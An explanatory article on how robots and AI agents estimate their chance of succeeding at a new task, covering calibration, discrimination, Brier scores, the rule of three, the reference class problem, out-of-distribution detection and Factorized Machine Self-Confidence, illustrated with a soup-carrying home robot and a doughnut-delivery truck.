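# Why robots and people find it hard to judge what a robot does not know, and who should assess the risk

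## What does it mean for a robot to know whether it can do a task?

Robot self-assessment is a robot's own estimate of how well it can do a task in a particular setting. Engineers want such estimates because robots now receive requests that their designers never tested. The same is true of AI agents, which are programs that usually run on a language model and use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Before a machine attempts a task for the first time, someone has to judge whether it will succeed and how serious a failure would be. The person in charge or an outside assessor may make this judgment, and the machine itself may make part of it.

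Suppose a home robot has carried plates, cups and laundry for months but has never moved an open container of liquid. Its owner asks it to take a full pan of hot soup from the stove to the table. This is a new task, meaning a task, or a familiar task under new conditions, for which the robot has no record of its own attempts. The owner is the supervisor, the person who decides whether the robot may try. She wants the robot to give her an in-advance estimate, a probability of success that it reports before it starts.

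Researchers already show people such estimates. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants read a robot's estimate that it would get a Coke can into a basket three times out of five. They also read its record on a similar task, moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot, where it had succeeded seven times out of ten. Unlike that record, the estimate is a forecast, and its value depends on how the robot produced it.

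Some changes to a task hardly affect whether a robot can do it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) discusses a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts. The truck can probably deliver bread or medical supplies just as well, since the cargo does not make the driving harder. But it may not be able to follow a late instruction to avoid every pothole if its designers never allowed for one. Carrying the soup instead of a plate is more like the pothole instruction, because the robot now has to brake and turn without tilting what it holds, even though the route from stove to table is the same.

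### Performance and competence

If the robot crosses the room without spilling the soup, the owner has seen one performance, which is what a system did on one occasion. She has not seen its competence, the ability to reach a stated standard on a task under stated conditions. Cognitive scientists took this distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and a well-prepared student who fails it out of anxiety. Similarly, a robot may get the soup across because the pan happened to be half empty, or drop it because the cat ran under its wheels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers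 may show that it has the relevant ability.

So competence has to be inferred, and a few successes support only a weak inference. A robot that succeeds at 75% of its carries in the long run will still complete five in a row about a quarter of the time. For machine learning, *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts the definition of the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who attribute a capability to a model only if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries". Their definition also excludes success by coincidence, such as when a model has memorised the answers.

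Israelsen and colleagues break competence into parts, which makes it easier to see what a claim about competence leaves unspecified. They use "agent" to mean only the decision-making software, including its algorithms, models, data and any approximations the designers built in. The context includes the hardware, the starting state and the surroundings. The outcome is the result of the agent's actions. The standard is the benchmark for that outcome, and the evaluator compares the two. The evaluator can be a user, a designer, a separate monitoring program or the agent itself, and in the last case the evaluation is a self-assessment.

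For the soup, the context includes the strength of the robot's arm, the fill level of the pan and the rug in the hallway. The standard might be "no more than a spoonful on the floor, and on the table within two minutes". A different rug or a stricter standard can make a competent robot incompetent, even if its software stays the same. Israelsen and colleagues therefore contrast a vague claim, that a delivery drone can fly far with heavy packages in rough weather, with a usable one, that it can fly five miles carrying two kilograms at 25 knots, below 500 feet, in winds under 10 knots. They build on these definitions in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a method that scores five aspects of a robot's decision-making.

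According to Cao, Gautam and colleagues in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, a robot needs three things to assess its own proficiency (roughly, its competence): algorithms it can combine to do the task, a performance standard, and an estimate of its own performance to compare with that standard. The home robot might lack the first. If it has routines for gripping and driving but none for keeping a liquid level, it can't do the task, and there is no need to estimate a probability. The standard is a different problem, because the robot can't work out from its sensors how much soup the owner will tolerate on her carpet. Cao and colleagues take the standard as given and estimate performance by checking whether the assumptions behind the robot's algorithms hold.

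Even checking for suitable algorithms and hardware takes work. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent a written description of the robot it controlled, a simulated one-armed TIAGo, with a list of what remained unknown about the robot. The agent had to write a program for grasping a drink can and placing it on a sofa. With the description, it produced a working program in 50.4 minutes, and 4 of its 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without the description, all 19 attempts failed and the agent used up its 110 minutes. This was a single comparison in simulation, and it did not test whether the agent could predict its own success.

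### Before, during and after the attempt

A robot can assess itself before, during and after a task, for a different purpose each time. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) imagine a rescue worker who asks a robot whether it can get into a partly collapsed building. The robot reports an open path. Once inside, it reports that a door will not open, and the worker tells it to look for a hole in the wall. Afterwards it explains how it got through, and the worker tells it to remember such holes. Frasca and colleagues conceded that robots could not yet hold such conversations, and demonstrated a simpler version on a small humanoid robot.

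An answer before the attempt helps people decide whether to send the robot, send someone else, or change the task. For a task that a robot has never done, Frasca and colleagues propose calculating the probability of success from the individual actions. For each action, the robot stores the conditions that must hold before and during it and the chance that it works. If the actions form a simple sequence, the robot can multiply those chances. For example, if carrying soup takes five steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and the steps fail independently, the whole task has about a 77% chance of success. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the five numbers and the assumption of independence.

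An assessment during the attempt lets the robot slow down, change its plan or stop. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found fewer task failures when people received the robot's assessment beforehand, but notes that in longer or more complex tasks such an assessment can quickly become outdated. A person who relies on it may then push the robot past its limits. Some newer systems therefore combine assessments made before and during the attempt. In *Next-Manip* (2026), a language model lists the capabilities the task requires once, before the robot moves, and the system reuses that list in about 49 further classifications per episode. The list does not give a probability of success.

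A robot may be unable to tell whether it succeeded, even after the task is over. On the robot that Guarino and colleagues used, a "success" signal from the gripper meant only that the fingers had reached their commanded position within tolerance. No sensor could show whether they still held the object. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) describe assessment after a task as a way to inform later behaviour and longer-term learning. A robot that records such gripper signals as successes will base its next advance estimate on an unreliable record.

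### Two ways for an estimate to be wrong

Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, predict whether a robot will complete each of the same 100 tasks. The robot completes 50. A gives every task a 50% chance of success. B gives a 90% chance to each task the robot completes and an 80% chance to each task it fails.

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that tasks with an 80% forecast succeed 80% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated, but B is not, because all the tasks it forecasts at 80% fail. B's average forecast is 85% and the success rate is 50%, so B is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

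Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. B scores 1, the maximum, while A scores 0.5, no better than random guessing.

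The Brier score takes in both properties. For each task one subtracts the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the forecast and squares the difference, then averages over all tasks:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. A is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. B scores 0.01 on each success and 0.64 on each failure, which averages to 0.325. A therefore beats B by this measure, even though B separates successes from failures perfectly and A cannot tell any task from another.

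Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies to human judgements, explains the result. The score equals uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how often tasks succeed overall. Calibration error, which Murphy confusingly called "reliability", is the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort the tasks into groups with different success rates.

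| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 50% | 85% |
| Actual success rate | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.325 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 |

Which fault is worse depends on the decision. A supervisor who uses a fixed threshold needs calibrated forecasts. Suppose she allows any task with a forecast of at least 75%. With B's forecasts she allows all 100 tasks and gets 50 failures. With A's she allows none, so she avoids the failures but loses 50 successes. Now suppose she has time to do half the tasks herself and wants to leave the robot the easier half. B's ranking lets her divide them perfectly, and the robot fails at none of its 50 tasks. A's forecasts don't show which tasks are easier, so she can expect about 25 failures among the robot's 50.

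The owner has a single yes-or-no decision to make about the soup, with nothing to rank, so she needs a probability that matches the actual success rate. Calibration protects her from B's overly optimistic 80%, but it does not make A's 50% informative. One attempt also cannot show whether either forecaster is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts.

B's fault is also easier to correct. Anyone who has seen the results can relabel 90% as 100% and 80% as 0%, which brings B's Brier score down to zero. Relabelling can't help A, who gave the same forecast every time. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) compares formal versions of this correction on a simulated navigating robot and on a real robot arm that arranged blocks. One version fits an S-shaped curve from forecasts to outcomes, and another allows any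 curve that never falls. Both need a record of past forecasts and results, which a robot doesn't have for a new task.

Real systems show both faults. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), the researchers instruct a robot's planning model to estimate its chance of success and explicitly tell it not to anchor on 0.8. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 language models as software agents on a customer-service benchmark and a general-assistant benchmark. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where it had got worse in some of the newest models. The researchers asked for each model's confidence after it had finished, so their results do not show how well the models would have forecast their success before starting.

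### From a probability to a risk judgement

A risk judgement combines the chance of failure, the harm that failure would do, and a decision on whether that harm is acceptable, so even a perfect forecast would not settle whether the robot should carry the soup. If the robot has a 5% chance of dropping a pan of cold water, the owner might have to mop the floor. At the same 5% chance, dropping a pan of hot soup near a toddler playing in the hallway could put the child in hospital.

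Rabanser and colleagues use Kaplan and Garrick's classical formula, in which risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its expected severity. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the fact that a system which behaves safely 99% of the time does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), it is common for most of an AI agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be disastrous. A success rate cannot be used to predict which kind the next failure will be.

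Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who bears the harm and what else could be done. For example, the owner can carry the pan herself. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. They cite a far stricter standard from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

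As these researchers define it, self-assessment covers only the chance of failure. A designer can include some harms in the standard, for example by counting any splash on a person as a failure, and the robot can then estimate how likely it is to meet that standard. But a person first has to think of the splash and decide how small its probability must be before the robot may lift the pan.

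## Why is a first attempt so hard for a robot to judge in advance?

The chance of failure is the part of the risk that a robot may be able to estimate for itself. But before a first attempt, it has no earlier attempts to count, so it has to rely on a model of the task that nobody has compared with a real attempt. In a task with many steps, small errors in that model can add up to a large error in the estimate.

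### No attempts to count

Suppose the home robot has carried n plates without dropping one. Its failure rate, p, may still be above zero. A robot that drops one plate in a hundred has an 82% chance of carrying twenty in a row safely. In general, if the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, statisticians discard every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value is the 95% upper bound, and it solves the equation

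(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It is accurate for more than about 30 attempts and too high for fewer.

| Successes without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | undefined |
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
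| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Before the first attempt, the left side of the equation is 1 for any failure rate below 100%, so the owner cannot rule out any of those rates. After one safe carry, she can rule out only rates above 95%.

Judging the risk of rare, severe failures requires the longest records. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2016 calculation by RAND, an American policy institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would need more than 27 years to cover that distance.

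Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, produces a forecast even when there have been no attempts. It puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. For a new task, the result is always 50%, whether the task is carrying soup, carrying a sealed jar or juggling knives, because it depends entirely on the starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely. A robot that used the rule for new tasks would be no more informative than forecaster A.

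Facts about how a robot was built and tested are also evidence, even without a success rate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects to treating a car's accident-free miles as all that is known about it. Vehicle builders take precautions that justify some confidence before the first drive, and test miles add to that confidence. In the soup example, the owner might know that the arm can lift five kilograms and that the manufacturer tested the gripper on hot handles. Such facts make some failures less likely, but they don't give a success rate for the whole task.

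The post also acknowledges that the calculation assumes driving conditions will stay as they were, which they normally don't. The calculation is still useful, according to the post, because a safety claim that fails even under this generous assumption must be too optimistic.

### Which past attempts count?

The robot has a record of other tasks, but someone has to decide which of them are similar enough to carrying soup to base a forecast on. Different choices lead to different forecasts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

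Suppose the robot's log contains 490 successes in 500 trips from the stove to the table, 40 successes in 50 carries of objects heavier than two kilograms, and 6 successes in 10 first attempts at any task. The soup task belongs to all three classes, so the forecast could be 98%, 80% or 60%. If the owner allows only tasks with a forecast of at least 75%, whether she allows this one depends on which class is used.

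A robot cannot judge a first attempt using only past attempts that match it exactly, because there are none. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out that a class that has to match an individual in every respect turns out to be empty. They trace a milder rule, to use the most specific class with reliable data, back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. This rule works when one class lies inside another, as "trips with a full cup" lies inside "trips with a cup". It gives no way to choose between "trips from the stove" and "heavy objects", because each contains tasks that the other lacks.

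Roth and Tolbert illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the people who attended, 99% failed to pay, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout in the crowd. The evidence supports a probability of 99%, 10% or 33% that he failed to pay, depending on which group we use, and there are no data on people who are both Canadian and former boy scouts.

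*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating the forecast as a degree of belief rather than a frequency doesn't solve the problem, because one still has to say which facts about the world should constrain the belief. Machine learning doesn't solve it either. According to Roth and Tolbert, training a model amounts to finding the groups automatically, and equally accurate neural networks often disagree about individual cases.

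This problem has a solution for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose a manufacturer has two forecasting programs for its 10,000 home robots, and on a large set of tasks one program forecasts 90% where the other forecasts 60%. The manufacturer can treat the tasks on which they disagree as a reference class. Once it has enough results from that class, it can show that at least one of the programs is wrong and correct it. After this process, the two programs can't still differ widely on a large share of tasks. But this is little help to an owner who is about to let her robot carry soup for the first time, unless other robots of the same type have already carried soup in similar kitchens.

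### The estimate comes from the model that may be wrong

A robot can also forecast from a model of how its actions work, without looking for similar tasks. It then does not have to choose a reference class, but its forecast depends on what the designers put into the model.

Israelsen and colleagues explain why any such model will be incomplete. Robots and their designers are both "boundedly rational", the economist Herbert Simon's term for reasoning with limited information and computing power. The designers have to choose which quantities the robot tracks, how finely it searches for a plan and which data it learns from. Each choice is an assumption about what matters. If the assumptions hold, the robot will probably do the task about as well as its designers intended, but its chance of success often drops sharply if one fails.

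In their main example, a doughnut truck has to reach its destination before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. The gang's position is unknown, but sensors along the roads give clues. The designers have modelled how the truck moves and how the gang usually behaves, but they may not have considered how unusual weather affects the sensors. Suppose the truck calculates a 95% chance of getting through, and heavy rain then disables half the sensors. If the model doesn't account for rain, the forecast is 95% whether or not it rains.

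The rain is an unmodelled event, something that affects the outcome but has no place in the system's model of the task. To allow for such events, one would have to split the chance of success into two parts:

P(success) = P(success if the model is complete) × P(the model is complete) + P(success if it is not) × P(it is not)

Here "complete" means that nothing outside the model affects the outcome. The truck has calculated only the first factor, 95%. Suppose a cautious engineer puts the chance that the model is complete at 80%. The case where the model is complete then contributes 95% of 80, or 76 percentage points. The case where it is incomplete contributes between 0 and 20 points, so the true chance of success is between 76% and 96%. To narrow the range, the engineer would need to know how often the truck succeeds when something she hasn't thought of happens.

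Philosophers of science call "something that is not on our list" the catch-all hypothesis. It comes up when they use Bayes' theorem to compare scientific theories, because the probability of one theory depends on how well all its rivals explain the evidence, including those nobody has proposed. A catch-all makes no definite prediction, so there is no obvious way to calculate how well it fits the evidence. The 80% for the truck is also a guess. A designer could estimate it from how often the model had proved incomplete on earlier tasks, but she would have to choose a reference class by deciding which earlier tasks to count.

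Leaving the event out can also prevent the robot from learning about it. If a model gives an event a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability under Bayes' theorem. Statisticians therefore advise against assigning a probability of zero or one to anything that logic alone doesn't settle, a principle known as Cromwell's rule. A robot whose model doesn't include wet floors may slide into the table and conclude that its wheel sensor is faulty, because that is the best explanation its model allows.

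Designers can lower all forecasts by a fixed margin for surprises, say 15 percentage points. This may improve calibration on average, but it doesn't improve discrimination, because it lowers the forecast for a familiar plate as much as the forecast for the soup.

The robot could instead check its assumptions, as Cao and colleagues have it do while it is working. Israelsen and colleagues doubt that these checks can cover everything. A complex system may rest on so many assumptions that checking them would need more computing power than the original decision-making. Designers also can't list every way an assumption might fail, or know beforehand which failures will matter. A task can also succeed even if an assumption fails. For example, the truck may still get through if the gang's motorcycles break down.

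Another check compares the model's predictions with records of what happened. Israelsen and colleagues note that the truck can't run this check before its first delivery on a new road network if its designers specified the model by hand. They suggest instead testing properties of the model itself, such as whether it contains any plan that reaches the destination with some minimum probability. Such a test can show that a model is too crude for planning, but it can't reveal a hazard that the model omits.

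### Why the errors tend towards overconfidence

Israelsen and colleagues compare the problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little competence in an area tend to overestimate their ability in it. A person who lacks the knowledge to do a job well may also lack the knowledge to notice that she is doing it badly. Similarly, a robot whose model doesn't account for soup sloshing will plan too fast a turn, and will use the same model to predict that the turn is safe.

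Israelsen and colleagues' own method offers some protection. Its score for expected outcomes, for example, can be trusted only if the planning software and the model also score well. An outside person also sets the standard, so the robot can't lower it. But they call this protection limited, because most of the data behind the scores still come from the robot's own version of the task.

The comparison with people explains why a robot may miss its own errors, but not why those errors should be optimistic. An incomplete model can also make a robot too pessimistic, for example if the model leaves out the pan's tight lid.

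One reason to expect a robot to be too optimistic is that it chooses the plan with the highest estimated chance of success. Suppose it considers ten ways to carry the soup, each of which would really succeed 80% of the time. Each estimate is independently ten points too high or ten points too low, with equal chance, so the estimates are unbiased. But the chance that at least one of them is 90% is above 99.9%, so the robot will almost always report 90% for a plan that succeeds 80% of the time. This effect grows as the robot compares more plans and as its estimates become less accurate. Estimates are likely to be least accurate for new tasks.

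### Long tasks multiply small errors

Suppose carrying the soup takes twenty steps instead of five, from gripping the handles to letting go of them. If the steps still fail independently and each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds 67% of the time (0.98^20). If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the task succeeds only 36% of the time. A robot that estimates 98% per step when the true rate is 95% therefore overestimates its chance of completing the task by 31 percentage points.

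Measuring each step's success rate accurately enough takes a lot of data. To complete the task 90% of the time, the robot must succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that a single step is this reliable would take about 600 attempts without a failure.

Steps often do not fail independently, because one cause can affect many of them. Suppose the kitchen floor is dry on 80% of days, when each step succeeds 99% of the time, and greasy on the other 20%, when each step succeeds 79% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 95%. The robot completes the whole task on 82% of dry days and less than 1% of greasy days. Overall, it succeeds on 66% of days instead of 36%, because the failures are concentrated on the greasy days.

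The owner asks about one particular day, so the average of 66% may badly mislead her. A new task can have the same effect as the greasy floor. If the pan is heavier than anything the robot has carried, every turn and every stop may become less reliable at once. The success rates the robot measured with plates would then all be too high.

Unless we know how the failures of different steps are related, we can only calculate limits on how often the task succeeds. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the chances for the individual steps. With twenty steps that each fail 2% of the time, that sum is 40%, so the task succeeds at least 60% of the time. If each step fails 5% of the time, the sum is 100%, and the lower limit on success falls to zero. The task reaches the upper limit if all the steps fail on the same occasions, which makes it as reliable as a single step.

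The robot may also be able to retry a failed step. The following table assumes that there are twenty steps and that a second try, where allowed, is as likely to succeed as the first and independent of it.

| Assumption | Each step succeeds 98% of the time | Each step succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, no retry | 67% | 36% |
| Independent failures, one retry, robot notices half of its failures | 81% | 59% |
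| Independent failures, one retry, robot notices every failure | 99% | 95% |
| No retry, failures related in the least favourable way | 60% | 0% |
| No retry, failures related in the most favourable way | 98% | 95% |

Recovery helps a great deal, but only if the robot notices the failure. The robot that Guarino and colleagues used could not tell whether its gripper still held an object. Some steps also allow no second try. If five of the twenty steps could spill the soup, and the robot can retry only the other fifteen, a 95% success rate per step gives about a 75% success rate for the whole task. If the first grip failed because the handle was greasy, the second will probably fail too.

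The same arithmetic applies to software agents, although they can often undo more of their mistakes than robots can. An agent that makes a mistake while reorganising a company's files can restore a backup, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many robots learn parts of their model from examples, and a learned model can be most confident where it has no examples. Suppose a robot learns to predict whether an object will stay in its gripper, but it has handled only cups weighing 100 to 500 grams. The light plastic ones often slipped, while the heavier mugs usually stayed in the gripper.

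A simple model called logistic regression first calculates a score and then converts it into a probability:

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

Suppose that after training, a robot's score for an object is 0 at 200 grams and rises by 1 for every further 100 grams. A 500-gram mug has a score of 3, which means a 95% chance of staying in the gripper, and that fits the training examples. A three-kilogram pan of soup has a score of 28, so the calculated chance that it slips is less than one in a trillion. But the robot has never held anything nearly so heavy, and the pan may be too heavy for its fingers.

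Training didn't correct this error because it adjusts the model only where it has examples. Countless other formulas fit the cups equally well, including some in which very heavy objects always fall. Neural networks are more flexible, but many are made of linear pieces, so their scores also change at a constant rate far enough from the training data in a given direction. This usually drives the probability towards 0 or 1. If a network sorts inputs into known categories, its probabilities must also add up to 100% across those categories, even when the input belongs to none of them.

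A probability alone also doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from chance ("aleatoric" uncertainty) or ignorance ("epistemic" uncertainty). Suppose one robot has carried soup 1,000 times and succeeded 500 times, while another has never tried. By Laplace's rule, both have a 50% chance of success next time. If each then succeeds once, the first robot's forecast rises only to 50.05%, while the second's rises to 67%.

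The owner would learn almost nothing from another trial with the experienced robot, so she would do better to change the task, perhaps by filling the pan only halfway. With the inexperienced robot, she could learn a lot from a few trips with cold water.

### Can a robot at least recognise that a task is unfamiliar?

The robot may not need to forecast its success on new tasks. It might be enough for it to recognise that it doesn't know, and to leave the soup to the owner. Researchers call a basic form of this ability out-of-distribution detection. A detector is trained only on familiar inputs and then has to pick out unfamiliar ones from a mixture of both. The theory covers learning algorithms in general, so its limits apply to both robots and software agents.

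Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest error rate that its set of possible rules allows as it receives more examples of familiar inputs. It must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

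They proved that this is impossible if the combinations include all those in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, an empty pan and a full one look the same from the side. If the robot has handled only empty pans, a detector that accepts every such image will wrongly accept full pans, and one that rejects every such image will wrongly reject empty ones. The best compromise depends on how often full pans will turn up, which the robot can't learn from its training images.

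Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar. Without that overlap, detection is learnable for detectors based on ordinary fully connected neural networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They proved similar impossibility results when they measured detection by the area under the curve, the measure that gave forecaster B a perfect score.

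Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition to allow algorithms that need an unpredictable number of examples, as long as they eventually stop with a good detector. Even then, it was not enough that familiar and unfamiliar cases didn't overlap, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many borders between them.

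Detection becomes possible if a gap of at least some fixed size separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a familiar example and reject everything else. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, one can say in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri found other favourable conditions, such as familiar inputs whose probability density varies smoothly.

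All these proofs concern the worst case. An algorithm that fails on some combinations may still work well on those that robots meet, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be why practical detectors do reasonably well on standard tests. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere, but they found reason for optimism about images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style.

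Recognising an unfamiliar task can be easier than predicting success. The robot needs a record of what it has handled and a way to measure how far the new task is from that record, but it doesn't need a record of failures. For example, if everything it has carried weighed less than 500 grams, a three-kilogram pan is far outside its experience, and its force sensor can register the difference as soon as it starts to lift. Giving up at that point does little harm, because the owner can carry the pan herself.

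A first attempt is harder to judge in advance when a small difference in what the robot senses makes a large difference to the outcome. For example, a thin film of oil on a handle may be invisible to its camera. The danger may also appear only after the robot has answered. The kitchen can look entirely familiar when someone makes a request, and a cat can run under the robot's wheels a few seconds later.

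Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect predictor of failure. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It would fail at 20 of the unfamiliar tasks and 30 of the familiar ones. If it had a perfect detector of unfamiliar tasks and refused every task detected, it would avoid only 20 of the 50 failures and turn down 80 tasks that it could have done. Its owner would soon switch the detector off.

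The owner already knows that carrying soup is new to the robot. Israelsen and colleagues would have the robot report its lack of experience as a separate low score, even when it fully understands what the user wants. That is less misleading than a 95% forecast alone, but every first attempt would get a low score for experience, whether the robot is carrying soup or a sealed jar. The owner would learn more if the robot reported that the pan is six times as heavy as anything it has carried and that the contents can move. She could then pour out half the soup or have the robot make the trip with cold water first.

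## Can a robot predict its success by simulating the task?

A robot that has a model of a task can estimate its chance of success before it starts by simulating the task many times. This method is attractive for new tasks because it requires no real attempts at the task as a whole. But the estimate doesn't account for events that the model leaves out, because they never happen in the simulation.

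### A task as states, actions and rewards

Israelsen and colleagues build their method on the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of tasks that require a series of decisions with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- the states, which are the situations that can arise
- the actions available in each state
- the transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action
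- the reward, a number for each step that expresses how good or bad it is

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

In the doughnut truck example, a state consists of the positions of the truck and the motorcycle gang on the road network. At each time step the truck can go straight, turn left or right, go back, or stay where it is. In some of the experiments, the truck reached its chosen intersection with a probability of 70% and otherwise ended up at a different neighbouring one. The example rewards are −100 for each time step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck, and +1,000 for reaching the destination. A truck that arrives after five time steps on the road finishes with a total reward of +500.

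A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a solver is a program that searches for a policy with a high average total reward. On a small road network, a solver can find the best policy exactly. On a large one this takes too long, so the truck has to use an approximation. One common approximate solver is Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many futures from the current state, each for a limited number of steps, and picks the action that leads to the best results.

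Once the truck has a policy, it can simulate the delivery. It follows the policy from the starting state, draws each next state at random using the model's probabilities, and adds up the rewards until the run ends. Repeating this many times shows the average result and how widely the results vary. In one example, Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 deliveries with an optimal policy, and the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived. Because the policy was already the best one for that model, better planning could not have improved these odds. To improve them, a supervisor would have to change the task, for example by choosing a different starting point.

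### Five factors

The simulated results depend on the difficulty of the delivery, but also on whether the truck has understood what its supervisor wants and whether its model of the gang is accurate. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence therefore scores five factors separately.

| Factor | Question | Is there a working measure? |
|---|---|---|
| User's intent | Do the robot's goals and rewards match what the user wants? | In part |
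| Model validity | Do the model's predictions match reality? | For some models, if the robot has records of earlier runs |
| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough, given the model? | Yes |
| Expected outcomes | Will the policy usually meet the standard? | Yes |
| Past experience | How did this robot and others do on similar tasks? | Not yet |

Measuring how well a robot has understood its user requires checking two things. The first is whether the rewards rank outcomes as the user would, and existing methods could be adapted to check this. The second is whether the model includes everything the user cares about. If the owner of the home robot wants the carpet kept dry, but no state in the robot's model records whether the carpet is wet, no choice of rewards can express her wish. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can detect such a gap.

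Statisticians have long been able to test a model's validity by checking how well its transition probabilities fit a record of events. These tests work when someone can write the probabilities down. Many modern robots use models that exist only as a simulator or a neural network, and devising equivalent tests for these is still an open problem.

The two factors with working measures concern what the robot does with its model, assuming the model is the right one. The other three concern whether it is the right one, which is usually more uncertain on a new task.

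### From simulated runs to a score

To score the expected outcomes, the user first sets a threshold, which is the lowest total reward that she would accept. With the truck's rewards, a threshold of zero means that it must arrive within ten time steps without the gang catching it. The robot then compares how far its simulated runs end above and below the threshold:

ratio = average gain above the threshold / average shortfall below it

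Both averages cover all the runs. A run that ends below the threshold counts as a gain of zero, and one that ends above it counts as a shortfall of zero. The ratio can be any number from zero to infinity, so the method converts it into a score between −1 and 1:

score = (average gain − average shortfall) / (average gain + average shortfall)

A score of 0 means that the average gain equals the average shortfall. The score is positive whenever the average total is above the threshold, because the average gain minus the average shortfall equals the average total minus the threshold.

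Suppose the truck simulates ten deliveries. Eight end at +500, and two end at −1,000 because the gang catches the truck. With a threshold of zero, the average gain is 0.8 × 500 = 400 and the average shortfall is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The ratio is 2 and the score is 200/600, or about 0.33.

Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing vehicles and wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. If the truck's model doesn't include ambushes, its forecast stays the same, even if the ambushes would turn three of the eight successes into failures.

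| | In the truck's simulation | With the ambush |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end at +500 | 8 | 5 |
| Runs that end at −1,000 | 2 | 5 |
| Average total | +200 | −250 |
| Average gain | 400 | 250 |
| Average shortfall | 200 | 500 |
| Ratio | 2 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The truck reports a score of 0.33 when the correct score is −0.33. More simulated runs would only measure the wrong forecast more precisely.

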